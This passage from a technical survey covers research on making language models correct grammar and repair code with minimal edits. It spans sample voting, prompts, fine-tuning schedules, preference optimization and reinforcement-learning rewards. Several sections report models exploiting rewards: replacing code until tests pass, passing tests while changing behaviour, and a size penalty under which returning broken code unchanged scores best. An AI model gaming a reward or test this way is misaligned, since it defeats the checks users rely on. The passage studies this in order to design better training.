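- Our results suggest that the new timetable reduces absences.
- Our results indicate that the new timetable may reduce absences.
- Our results suggest that the new schedule may reduce absences.
- Our results suggest that the new timetable may reduce absenteeism.

| Edit | Votes | Kept with a threshold of three? |
|---|---|---|
| "suggests" to "suggest" | 4 | Yes |
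| "abscences" to "absences" | 4 | Yes |
| "suggests" to "indicate" | 1 | No |
| "may" to "can" | 1 | No |
| "may reduce" to "reduces" | 1 | No |
| "timetable" to "schedule" | 1 | No |
| "abscences" to "absenteeism" | 1 | No |

The result is "Our results suggest that the new timetable may reduce absences", which fixes both errors and changes nothing else. All five samples contained an unwanted edit, so choosing the best of them could not have produced this sentence. Because the last step starts from the original, copying mistakes and chatter such as "Sure! Here is the corrected sentence" also disappear unless enough samples repeat them.

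Goto and colleagues took eight samples, and they used separate development texts to choose the threshold for each model and collection. The table compares voting with ordinary decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | F0.5 on BEA-2019 | F0.5 on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.5 → 64.0 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 → 63.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 → 68.7 | 38.5 → 42.9 |

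The gains came from higher precision, and recall fell in every case. On texts that needed many corrections, such as a collection of German learners' writing, voting lowered the score for all three models tested. Voting also made the prompt's wording matter less. Across ten prompts for Gemma 2 9B, the average score on the learners' sentences rose from 43.9 to 50.7, and the spread between prompts halved.

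The method generates eight answers for every text. Most of the benefit came from the first four answers on the learners' sentences and from all eight on the web text. A good prompt can require less computation. Karpo and Chernodub scored 68.8 on the same BEA-2019 test with a single pass of Qwen3-8B, using their tuned prompt and batches of five.

Voting fails when the samples share an unnecessary edit. If three of the five samples above had changed "may reduce" to "reduces", the vote would have kept the stronger claim. This happens often. On the web text, the best threshold for all three models was eight out of eight, yet only 38 to 42% of these unanimous edits matched the reference. Some of the rest were probably valid corrections the annotators missed, but many must be edits the model tends to make, which more samples will not remove. In one published example, changing "travelling" to "traveling"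 met a threshold of four out of eight.

Counting edits separately causes two other problems. The vote can keep one edit and reject another when the two make sense only together, such as the replacements for "perks" and "cons" in the self-driving-car essay. When an error has several good repairs, the vote can also split among them, so that none reaches the threshold and the error stays. A system could treat a split vote as a sign that it should ask the author, but this would not catch every such case, because a model may make the same guess every time.

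*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) takes the opposite approach by having a large model overcorrect on purpose, then using smaller fine-tuned models to correct its output.

### Getting a model to hold back for learners

The CASS post about English teaching in South Korea describes an attempt to stop GPT-4o from overcorrecting students' writing. J. P. Sumner, the teacher who wrote the post, worked with T. Dillon on 1,000 short essays by Korean writers. They first tried detailed instructions, such as to fix only clear errors and not to replace words with synonyms. The model kept reverting to overcorrection however they worded the instructions. Fine-tuning it on about 500 examples of minimal correction was much more reliable.

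GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the later results with Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a prompt can now come close to fine-tuning on at least one English test. But finding that prompt took about a hundred attempts, scored against thousands of corrected sentences. A teacher with 500 corrected essays and no evaluation software might still find fine-tuning easier.

The gap is wider in Ukrainian. Karpo and Chernodub (2026) report in *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* that the best prompt reached an F0.5 of 69.2, about four points below a system that other researchers had fine-tuned in 2023. They also sort the unnecessary edits into recurring patterns.

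| Pattern | Unnecessary edits in 1,274 sentences |
|---|---|
| Changing an en dash to an em dash where the rule does not apply | About 49 |
| Reformatting dialogue from quotation marks to dashes | About 40 |
| Replacing an acceptable word with a more literary one | About 30 |
| Changing the form of a preposition to suit the neighboring sounds | About 17 |
| Replacing one correct form of a word with another | No count given |

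Karpo and Chernodub blame habits that the models learned from English, where most of these choices do not arise. That explanation doesn't fit the second pattern very well, because setting off dialogue with dashes is a real Ukrainian convention. The models seem to have learned a preference and applied it where the writer had made another acceptable choice. They could do the same in many places in English, such as the choice between "learnt" and "learned" or whether to put a comma before "and" in a list.

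A single prohibition stopped the models from reformatting dialogue. The last pattern is much harder to prevent, because nobody can list every word that has two correct forms.

The minimal-edit prompt in this study also raised precision by 8 to 21 points while recall stayed about the same or rose, so it avoided most of the usual trade-off between the two. The English rule was mainly a general request for restraint, whereas the Ukrainian prompt named the errors to fix, explained conventions of the language and listed specific changes to avoid. This suggests that specific instructions work better than general ones, but the researchers changed the language along with the prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the language.

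More detailed prompts did not always help. A longer version of the prompt, tuned on other models, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 50% to 38%. Even the best combination of model and prompt got no corrections right for prepositions, conjunctions or the voice of verbs. These errors were rare in the test, so they barely affected the overall score, but they would matter to a writer who often gets prepositions wrong.

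### From learners' sentences to fluent prose

Results on learners' sentences may not carry over to long prose by fluent writers. The web text gives some idea of the difference, because it contained the fewest errors of any English collection that Goto and colleagues tested. With ordinary decoding, their three models' precision, the share of edits that matched the reference, was 52 to 58% on BEA-2019 but only 20 to 36% on the web text.

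The experiments also used mostly isolated sentences. A single sentence doesn't show whether the author has defined a term, uses fragments throughout or is repeating a phrase from the opening page. A whole chapter provides that context, but it also gives the model more opportunities to smooth the transitions and even out the tone. The batching and voting results don't show which effect is stronger.

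For fluent writers, though, a strict instruction is probably more useful than one would expect from the F0.5 scores, because a carefully written manuscript has few errors for the model to miss and a lot of correct text it could wrongly change.

### An example instruction

The following example instruction is for an author who wants errors corrected in a finished article. It draws on these findings, but the wording as a whole has not been tested.

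> Correct the errors in this text and leave everything else exactly as it is.

The opening avoids "rewrite", "revise" and "improve", which all invite new wording.

> Correct misspellings, missing or repeated words, wrong verb forms, verbs that do not agree with their subjects, and punctuation that is clearly wrong. Make the smallest change that fixes each error.

This list of permitted changes is similar to the one in the tuned Gemini prompt. It leaves out word choice because including it would allow synonym swaps. A learner who needs help with prepositions can add them to the list.

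> Do not replace correct words with synonyms, add or remove optional commas, or reorder sentences. Keep contractions, fragments, repeated terms and the text's spelling conventions. Keep words such as "may" and "suggests", and do not change numbers, names or quotations.

These prohibitions cover changes that models actually make. It is better to replace them with ones that fit the habits of the assistant in use than to add more, since long lists made some models too cautious.

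> If you are not sure that something is an error, leave it alone. If it is an error but the possible corrections mean different things, leave it alone and ask me about it in a list after the text.

The first sentence will leave some real errors uncorrected. The second covers cases like "The samples was stored", where any correction is a guess. Asking for a separate list keeps the queries out of the text, so the author doesn't have to remove them later.

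> Treat any comments attached to the text as background, and do not act on them. If there are no errors, return the text unchanged.

The first sentence is there because an expert's comments competed with the grammar request in the student essays. The last sentence makes clear that doing nothing is an acceptable answer.

If the instruction included a few corrected sentences from the author's earlier work as examples, along with some that needed no change, the assistant would probably miss fewer errors. Before using the instruction on a new article, the author can test it on a carefully proofread page and add any recurring overcorrections to the list of prohibitions.

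## Fine-tuning models to leave correct text alone

An instruction has to restrain an assistant every time someone uses it. Fine-tuning on examples of careful correction builds the restraint into the model itself. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, needs pairs of sentences: an original and a version in which a person has corrected only the errors. The model reads the original and predicts the corrected version one token at a time, and training lowers this loss:

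- Loss = −Σ log P(next token of the corrected version | the original and the corrected tokens so far)

When a model is trained to correct "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", the loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each word of the corrected sentence. Three of those four words are copied from the input, so even a sentence with an error mostly teaches copying. But if every input sentence in the data contains an error, the right output is never an exact copy, and the model learns to change something in every text.

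The mix of correct and incorrect sentences also affects how the model should handle doubtful cases. Suppose an unusual phrase appears in 60% of the sentences that contain an error and in 20% of those that don't. The probability that a sentence with this phrase contains an error depends on how common errors are in the data.

| Share of sentences with an error | Chance of an error when the phrase appears |
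|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 69% | 87% |
| 41% | 68% |
| 10% | 25% |

Researchers used to remove correct sentences from the training data because the small networks of the time copied too much and missed errors. Training them only on faulty sentences raised their recall. Staruch and colleagues suspected that large language models, which tend to edit too much, need correct sentences in their training data.

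### Adding correct sentences

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained it on two collections of mostly learners' writing, first on one of 28,400 sentences and then on the BEA-2019 training set of 34,300. About a third of the sentences needed no correction. One version of the data left these out, and another kept them. A third kept them and added a correct sentence for every faulty one, using the human correction as both the original and the answer ("Alice has a cat" stays "Alice has a cat").

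The last two columns convert the scores on the BEA-2019 development sentences into edits per 100 corrections in the reference.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Edits that match the reference | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 59 | 38 |
| Original mix, about two-thirds with errors | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 57 | 26 |
| Extra correct sentences, about 40% with errors | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 53 | 21 |

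Keeping the correct sentences in the training data removed 12 non-matching edits and only two matching ones. The minimal-edit rule in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt removed 25 non-matching edits but also 20 matching ones, so training seems to have made Gemma better at recognizing errors as well as more cautious. The second step, which added still more correct sentences, was a worse tradeoff because it removed five non-matching edits and four matching ones.

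The three versions also differ in size, since removing correct sentences leaves less to train on. Having less data could by itself have lowered precision, but it would be odd for it to also produce the highest recall of the three. A tendency to edit everything explains both results.

Missed errors in the training data have a similar effect to correct sentences. When Staruch and colleagues used Llama to fix the spacing in the data, it also changed the text of some examples, mostly by correcting errors the annotators had missed. They trained three models with and without these examples. Including them with the original annotations lowered recall in all three models, and including them with Llama's changes raised it, each by about a point or less. This is probably because an example with a missed error teaches the model to leave that error alone. For Gemma, the cleaned data did not improve the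 overall score (66.3, against 66.5 for the untouched data).

### A last stage with nothing to correct

Staruch and colleagues got their best results by changing the order of the examples. They trained the model first on the smaller collection, then on the BEA-2019 sentences that contain errors, and finally on only the correct ones, at a much lower learning rate (the setting that determines how far each example shifts the model). In the last stage, the answer is always identical to the original, so the model learns only to make no edits. With enough of this training, it would return every text unchanged.

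Adjusting the learning rate of the last stage therefore adjusts how cautiously the model edits. These results are for Gemma 2 9B, with extra correct sentences in the first collection.

| Learning rate in the last stage | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Other edits per 100 reference corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 63.6 | 31 |
| 0.0000002 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 66.2 | 25 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.5 | 50.1 | 67.2 | 18 |
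| 0.0000004 | 76.7 | 43.5 | 66.6 | 13 |
| 0.0000005 | 78.9 | 31.8 | 60.9 | 9 |

F0.5 is highest in the third row and almost as high in the fourth. Moving from the third row to the fourth removes about five unmatched edits but loses about seven corrections. A novelist with a finished manuscript might prefer the fourth row, while a student might prefer the second. The results are also very sensitive to this setting, with recall falling by 18 points between the third row and the fifth. Staruch and colleagues warn that every new model or dataset needs its own tuning.

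On the BEA-2019 test set, the 9B model reached an F0.5 of 77.4. With the same recipe and no further tuning, the larger Gemma 2 27B reached 78.70, with a precision of 82.3 and a recall of 67.0. That F0.5 is the record mentioned earlier, and Karpo and Chernodub matched the model's precision with their best prompt. The results are partly due to Gemma itself, since Llama 2 13B, an older model, scored only 72.7 after the same training, well below the smaller Gemma.

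The benefit of the schedule also depends on the test. On BEA-2019, it beat adding correct sentences alone by more than three points (77.4 to 74.1). On the CoNLL-2014 essays, it did slightly worse (69.2 to 69.4), and the 27B model scored 68.9. The BEA-2019 test comes from the same collection as the sentences in the last two stages, while CoNLL-2014 does not. So some of the gain probably comes from matching more closely one group of annotators' judgments about when to leave a sentence alone.

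### Edit-wise preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good corrections only. Preference optimization pairs each good correction with a bad one and trains the model to favor the good one. In a common form, direct preference optimization, the loss for an original sentence x, a good correction y⁺ and a bad correction y⁻ is:

- Loss = −log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])
- r(y) = log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x)

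P is the model in training, and P₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The score r(y) measures how much more probable the correction y has become since then. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good correction's score rises relative to the bad one's. As in the earlier account of human ratings, β controls how close the model stays to P₀.

This loss works less well when the two corrections are nearly identical, as they usually are in copy editing. Suppose the original is "Our results suggests that the new timetable may reduce absences", and the two corrections are:

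- Good: Our results suggest that the new timetable may reduce absences.
- Bad: Our findings suggest that the new timetable may reduce absences.

The model only needs to learn not to replace "results" with "findings". "Our" has the same probability in both versions, so it cancels out, but the eight words after the difference do not, because the text before them differs. Training makes "suggest that the new timetable" more probable after "results" and less probable after "findings", although those words are correct in both sentences. If each word is one token, the differing word receives one-ninth of the training signal in each version.

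Edit-wise preference optimization, which Jiehao Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives more weight to the tokens that belong to an edit. A simplified version of the score is:

- r(y) = Σ wₜ × [log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log P₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here wₜ is the weight of token t. If the weight is 5 for "results" and "findings" and 1 for every other token, their share of the signal in the example rises from 11% to 38%.

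The weights focus the training, but the choice of bad corrections determines what the model learns. With the same loss, the model learns to edit less if the bad corrections contain unnecessary synonyms, and to edit more if they leave errors in place.

The table compares Liang's model, a version of Mistral 7B, with the two Gemma models, using scores that Staruch and colleagues report.

| Model | BEA-2019 precision | BEA-2019 recall | BEA-2019 F0.5 | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 |
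|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, edit-wise | 78.2 | 68.1 | 75.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, schedule | 79.9 | 68.9 | 77.4 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, schedule | 82.3 | 67.0 | 78.7 | 68.9 |

The edit-wise model scores best on CoNLL-2014 and worst on BEA-2019. Because the starting models differ, these scores don't isolate the effect of the loss. They also make it hard to call either method better at minimal correction in general.

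### Overcorrecting first and restoring afterward

Two-stage systems let a large model change too much, then use a second model to reverse the unnecessary changes. *Leveraging What’s Overfixed* deliberately encourages overcorrection. In the first stage of its method, PoCO, the prompt tells GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can". The researchers dropped an earlier prompt's request to preserve the sentence structure. The second stage gives the original and the overcorrected version to a small fine-tuned model, T5-large, which writes the final text.

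The small model trains on two answers for each sentence. One is the ordinary human correction. The researchers build the other, the "recovered target", by keeping those of GPT-3.5's edits that match the human correction and restoring the original wording everywhere else. For example:

- Original: Our results suggests that the new timetable may reduce abscences.
- Overcorrected: Our findings suggest that the new schedule may reduce abscences.
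- Human correction: Our results suggest that the new timetable may reduce absences.
- Recovered target: Our results suggest that the new timetable may reduce abscences.

The recovered target still contains a misspelling because GPT-3.5 missed it. Training on that target therefore teaches the model only to undo bad edits, while training on the human correction teaches it to find what GPT-3.5 overlooked. On the BEA-2019 test, training on human corrections alone gave a precision of 73.9 and a recall of 69.7. Training on recovered targets alone gave 78.2 and 63.4. Training on a mixture kept nearly all of the precision from recovered targets and most of the recall from human corrections.

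The table compares GPT-3.5's overcorrected text with the final text from the mixture.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA-2019 test | 51.9 → 78.0 | 69.4 → 67.8 | 54.6 → 75.7 |
| BEA-2019 development | 48.3 → 62.3 | 54.8 → 45.3 | 49.4 → 57.9 |
| CoNLL-2014 | 55.1 → 69.5 | 57.9 → 51.9 | 55.6 → 65.1 |

In the first row, for every 100 reference corrections, the second stage cut the unmatched edits from about 64 to 19 and lost fewer than two good ones. The other two rows are less favorable. On the development sentences, the small model discarded about one in six of the corrections GPT-3.5 got right. On the BEA-2019 test, the single Gemma 2 27B model has almost the same recall as PoCO and higher precision, though it is about 35 times the size of T5-large.

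GPT-4.1 also rated 50 of the final sentences for preserving meaning and gave them an average of 4.98 out of 5. This suggests that the typical sentence kept its meaning, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a rare reversal like the one in the self-driving-car essay.

The researchers tried replacing T5 with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo. They gave each model the original text, an overcorrected version, an undercorrected version and tags marking the differences. Recall rose and precision fell, so the models mostly added to the overcorrection they were supposed to remove. Both models are old, and a current one might do better.

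The idea of correcting in two steps comes from earlier work on Chinese. In *Alirector*, Yang and Quan (2024) trained one model to correct a sentence and two others to compare that correction with the original and write a final version. One comparison model reads the original first and the other reads the correction first, because language models are sensitive to order. Running the extra models is slow, so Yang and Quan then trained the correction model to imitate the comparison models' probabilities.

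In one test with Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese language model, this reduced overcorrections from 462 to 366 and missed errors from 806 to 784. Precision rose from 51.8 to 58.6 and recall from 38.1 to 39.7. The improvement was larger on sentences by native speakers than on those by learners, where precision rose by less than a point and recall fell by about the same amount. Yang and Quan think native speakers' errors follow more regular patterns. Their result is therefore one of the few here that might apply better to experienced writers than to learners.

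They also tested which input the comparison needs. When they replaced the original with a second copy of the correction, precision on another set of native speakers' sentences fell from 66 to 60. When they replaced the correction with a second copy of the original, precision held steady but recall fell from 46 to 42. A model evidently needs the original to recognize an overcorrection. Adding a mechanism for copying words directly from the original did not help Baichuan2 on those sentences, which is more evidence that copying errors cause little of the problem.

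Developers who can't fine-tune the assistant can still fine-tune the second stage. *LM-Combiner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small rewriting model trained on little data can reduce overcorrection by closed systems such as ChatGPT.

### What the training costs

Training requires modest computing power. Staruch and colleagues trained each model in two or three hours on two or four data-center graphics cards, though they acknowledge that the finished models need too much memory for most people's own computers. The teacher in South Korea showed that a small project can work too. Finding the right settings takes longer than the training, and someone must repeat the search whenever the underlying model changes.

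Missed errors are a more serious drawback, especially if nobody else will proofread the text. The record-holding model misses a third of the corrections in the BEA-2019 references.

A less obvious drawback is that the training data pairs each sentence with a corrected version, never with a query to the author. If a learner wrote "The samples was stored at 4 °C" and the annotator chose "The samples were", the model learns to make that choice with confidence, even though the annotator was guessing. The loss would also penalize leaving the sentence unchanged. Developers could add examples in which the right answer is a note to the author, but they would have to write them because the standard collections don't include any.

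Like a tuned prompt, fine-tuning ties a model to one group of annotators and their house style. Zhan and colleagues argue that the lack of variety in references limits how well correction systems generalize. They used their judge of valid edits to add alternative corrections to the BEA-2019 data, and systems retrained on the larger set improved. For copy editing, though, the alternatives would need to be as restrained as the original corrections, and that judge favors edits that make a sentence more fluent. Staruch and colleagues, by contrast, defend their own models by arguing that closely fitting one style of correction can be what a user wants, since publishers and teachers have their own guidelines.

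The harm that is hardest to estimate comes from the kind of writing in the data. Between 65 and 72% of the sentences in the two training collections and CoNLL-2014 contain an error. Suppose only one in ten sentences in a careful writer's manuscript does. In the earlier example, a model trained on the 69% mix would put the probability of an error at 87% wherever the unusual phrase appeared, but the correct figure for this manuscript is 25%. Training on more correct sentences would help, ideally ones from the same kind of writing. Nobody has established what share of the training sentences should contain errors if the model is to edit a professional author's work, but the 40% that worked for learners is probably too high.

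### Whether the model can still rewrite

The same person who wants a light proofread today may want a paragraph rewritten tomorrow, so training an assistant to make minimal edits shouldn't leave it unable to rewrite. Staruch and colleagues conclude that a model can balance minimal and fluent correction, and their results offer some support. On JFLEG, a set of fluency corrections, their 9B and 27B models had GLEU scores of 62.9 and 62.4 respectively, compared with an average of 62.4 for the human references and 65.0 for GPT-4.

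JFLEG can't really show whether the fine-tuned models can still rewrite text, because much of it consists of small repairs. When Napoles and colleagues had people classify the changes, 69% of the corrected versions contained at least one minimal edit and only 25% contained a fluency edit. Even among sentences that sounded awkward, fewer than half received a fluency edit. A model can therefore score well by fixing the grammar and never rephrasing a clause. The test also repeated the instruction the Gemma models had received in training, to make "only minimal changes where necessary", rather than asking them to rewrite. A better test would ask the original and fine-tuned models to rewrite the same paragraph and compare the results. Researchers have studied the loss of other abilities more directly in models trained to repair code.

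One precaution would be to fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, use them only for copy edits, and use the original model for everything else. Another would be to train on both kinds of example, with a different instruction for each. Either way, the assistant would still have to recognize which kind of edit the user wants.

A third approach is to make the amount of editing adjustable. In *Controlling Grammatical Error Correction Using Word Edit Rate*, Hotate, Kaneko and colleagues (2019) observed that professional teachers correct some learners' sentences more heavily than others. So they labeled training examples with a word edit rate, which reflects how much of the sentence the human corrector had changed. With these labels, one model could produce several corrections of the same sentence, from light to heavy. It also corrected more accurately than a model trained without them.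 Users could potentially set the amount of editing themselves, whereas the developer fixes the learning rate in the Gemma schedule before anyone uses the model.

Large models may not need special labels. *Exploring Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) compared a request to revise a sentence "with proper grammar" with one "to improve fluency", and measured how much each changed the original. According to Karpo and Chernodub, changing the wording was enough to switch the model between minimal and fluent editing. A model fine-tuned on only one instruction has not been trained to respond to that difference.

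For copy editing, a strength setting has a drawback: it controls how much the model changes rather than what kinds of changes it makes. A low setting might stop the model from rewriting a paragraph but still let it delete "perhaps". Labels for kinds of edit would match users' requests more closely. ERRANT already sorts the edits in a reference by type, so a developer could make several versions of each training answer, such as one that corrects only spelling and another that corrects spelling and verb agreement. The developer would pair each version with an instruction naming the permitted changes. Because the spelling-only version would leave other errors in place, the model would learn that even a real error can be outside the authorized scope.

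## Reinforcement learning that rewards small edits

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model corrected texts to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A reward for small edits has to reflect both whether an edit worked and how much smaller it could have been.

In computer code, researchers can easily establish both the smallest correction and whether a repair works. They can plant a bug in a working function, so the smallest fix is to reverse that change. They can then run the function's tests to check whether a repair works, however the model wrote it. An essay has no known smallest correction and no such tests, so researchers have studied this kind of training most directly on code, where they call overcorrection "over-editing".

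### Repairing planted bugs

For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. A typical bug replaces "<" with "<=" or shifts the end of a range by one. Half of the functions can be fixed by changing a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark). In one function with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including many input checks that no test required.

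They measured how far each repair went beyond the smallest fix:

- Excess distance = d(repair, buggy code) − d(smallest fix, buggy code)

Here d is the edit distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of 0 means the model changed no more than it had to. A second measure, added cognitive complexity, counts the extra branches and nesting a reader has to follow. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for a small edit that fails.

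The first measure agrees well with human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority had a preference, they found the repair with less excess easier to review 95% of the time. But a large excess doesn't always mean overreach. In a check of 100 repairs with a large excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid fixes of another kind.

The researchers first asked each model to "Fix and complete my function", then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows the effect on some of the models, all using extended reasoning.

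| Model | Repairs that pass | Excess distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 92% | 0.060 → 0.033 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% → 93% | 0.075 → 0.059 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% → 88% | 0.097 → 0.048 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% → 88% | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.50 → 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% → 77% | 0.265 → 0.218 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% → 83% | 0.299 → 0.159 | 1.02 → 0.75 |
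| GPT-5 | 71% → 79% | 0.438 → 0.228 | 3.83 → 2.18 |

The extra clause reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and settings. On average, the excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The word "complete" may account for some of the original excess, since it implies that the function is unfinished and that the model should add code.

In grammatical error correction, a similar instruction made models miss more real errors. The results probably differ because every function here contained a bug and the prompt asked what was wrong, so the models had no reason to return the code unchanged. A smaller repair also has fewer chances to break something.

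Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess. In one family of models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the excess rose from 0.108 in the second-largest model to 0.127 in the largest. Reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models under the plain request, but it made DeepSeek V3.2's repairs larger when the request included the extra clause.

The researchers also took the 530 passing repairs with the most excess editing, across five models, and had GPT-5.5 classify them. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task in a new way instead of fixing the existing code. More worryingly, 35% changed what the function returned or did. One repair saved its measurements as a single list, where the original wrote them one per line. It still passed, so even with code, tests can miss a change in behavior.

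### Four ways to train for small repairs

Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with planted bugs. They compared four methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to reproduce the smallest fix.
- **Rejection sampling** had the model write eight repairs, then trained it on up to three that passed with the smallest edits.
- **Direct preference optimization** trained it to favor the smallest passing repair over the largest.
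- **Reinforcement learning** had it write 16 repairs and rewarded each one separately.

Each version was tested on the kinds of bug it was trained on, on 20 new kinds, and on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test. The original model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

| Method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess distance, new bugs | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
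| Supervised fine-tuning | 93% | 46% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78% | 78% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75% | 79% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 78% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to undo particular kinds of damage. The model undid these almost perfectly, but it fixed fewer than half of the new bugs and lost much of its general programming ability. With reinforcement learning, the model fixed about as many new bugs as with the other two methods, did about half as much excess editing, and kept its general programming ability.

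The reward for reinforcement learning was:

- 0.1 − excess distance, if the repair passes the tests
- −0.2, if it fails

A passing repair scores 0.1 if it has no excess and −0.15 if its excess is 0.25. If the excess is above 0.3, it scores lower than a failing repair. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the excess on new bugs was 0.189, compared with 0.050 under the reward that penalized excess, and the pass rate was lower, at 74%.

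A separate comparison used programs with exactly one bug each to measure how much training changed the original model. Reinforcement learning left the pass rate at about 75% and cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024. Preference optimization cut the excess further, to 0.013, but lowered the pass rate to 64%.

Training only a small set of added parameters worked nearly as well as training the whole model, and general programming ability was unaffected. That supports the precaution of keeping a separate add-on for copy edits. The training also reduced excess editing on real bugs in Java, a language absent from the training data. The 4B model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, although it fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

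### PRepair and the cost of rewarding only correctness

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, show that training can cause over-editing. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training favors those that beat the group's average:

- Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When training rewarded only correctness, repairs became more accurate, but the edits grew much larger. The models were evidently replacing code until it passed the tests. This is more direct evidence of a cause than the research on human ratings provides, though the reward here came from tests rather than raters.

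Their method, PRepair, first creates its own training data. The model writes 32 buggy versions of each correct program, and a selection step keeps the four that differ most from one another. After discarding versions that still passed the tests, the researchers had 10,242 examples in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

The model then learns to repair them. A failed repair earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, minus a small penalty if it changes more lines than the group's other correct repairs. The penalty applies only when enough of the group's attempts are correct, so the model learns to fix a bug before it learns to keep the fix small. In the main Python setting, the penalty is always below 0.05. It still matters when every attempt in a group passes, because size is then the only thing that separates their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation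 magnifies the difference.

Ke and colleagues introduced fix_p@k, a measure that scores the correctness and size of a fix together. It estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test while changing no more than p times as many lines as the known fix. When p and k are both 1, a single attempt must pass every test and change no more lines than the known fix. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

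| Version | Python: passes | Python: passes and is minimal | Verilog: passes | Verilog: passes and is minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

On Verilog, nearly all of PRepair's correct repairs were minimal, compared with about one in eight after training for correctness alone. The Python result is better evidence because people wrote those test bugs. Models wrote the Verilog test bugs, as they did the training bugs, and both sets came from the same collection of programs.

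### Editing another model's code

An assistant may also treat an author's draft differently from text it wrote itself. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, tested whether models change unfamiliar code more than their own. Five models each wrote versions of functions from public projects written in Rust. Every model then made the same requested changes to all the versions.

The four open models made smaller edits to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, showed no such pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the models succeeded in writing different functions, so their own code and the others' code did not always involve the same tasks. Models also wrote all the code, so the experiment doesn't show how they edit human-written code. If the pattern extends to prose,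 testing an assistant on AI-written drafts would underestimate how much it changes human-written ones.

Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits, with a reward that multiplies two terms:

- Reward = similarity × execution
- Similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size / developer's edit size)
- Execution = 0.2 if the code compiles + 0.4 × share of working tests that still pass + 0.4 × share of failing tests that now pass

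The size of an edit is roughly the number of characters changed times the number of lines changed. An edit as large as the developer's has a similarity of about 0.75.

Training cut the average edit by more than half, though some of that drop came from tasks the model failed. On other models' code, when the original and trained versions both passed every test, the trained version's edits were 26 to 42% smaller. The trained version also passed more tests on that code, partly because it stopped adding things nobody had requested. In one task, the original version invented a definition that prevented the code from compiling, while the trained one added only the case it needed. A strict prompt had no consistent effect on this model.

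### When the best policy is to do nothing

A size penalty can also be too strong. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and fixing its bug requires changing two of them. A simple reward gives 1 point for passing the tests and subtracts a weight times the fraction of the code changed.

| Candidate repair | Passes? | Share changed | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the code unchanged | No | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
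| Make the smallest fix | Yes | 2% | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Rewrite the function | Yes | 40% | 0.60 | −3 | −23 |

At a weight of 60, returning the broken code unchanged scores highest. A weight of 10 seems safe only if the model finds the fix often enough. If a two-token edit succeeds one time in ten, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so doing nothing again scores higher. The model would learn to leave code unchanged, starting with the hardest bugs.

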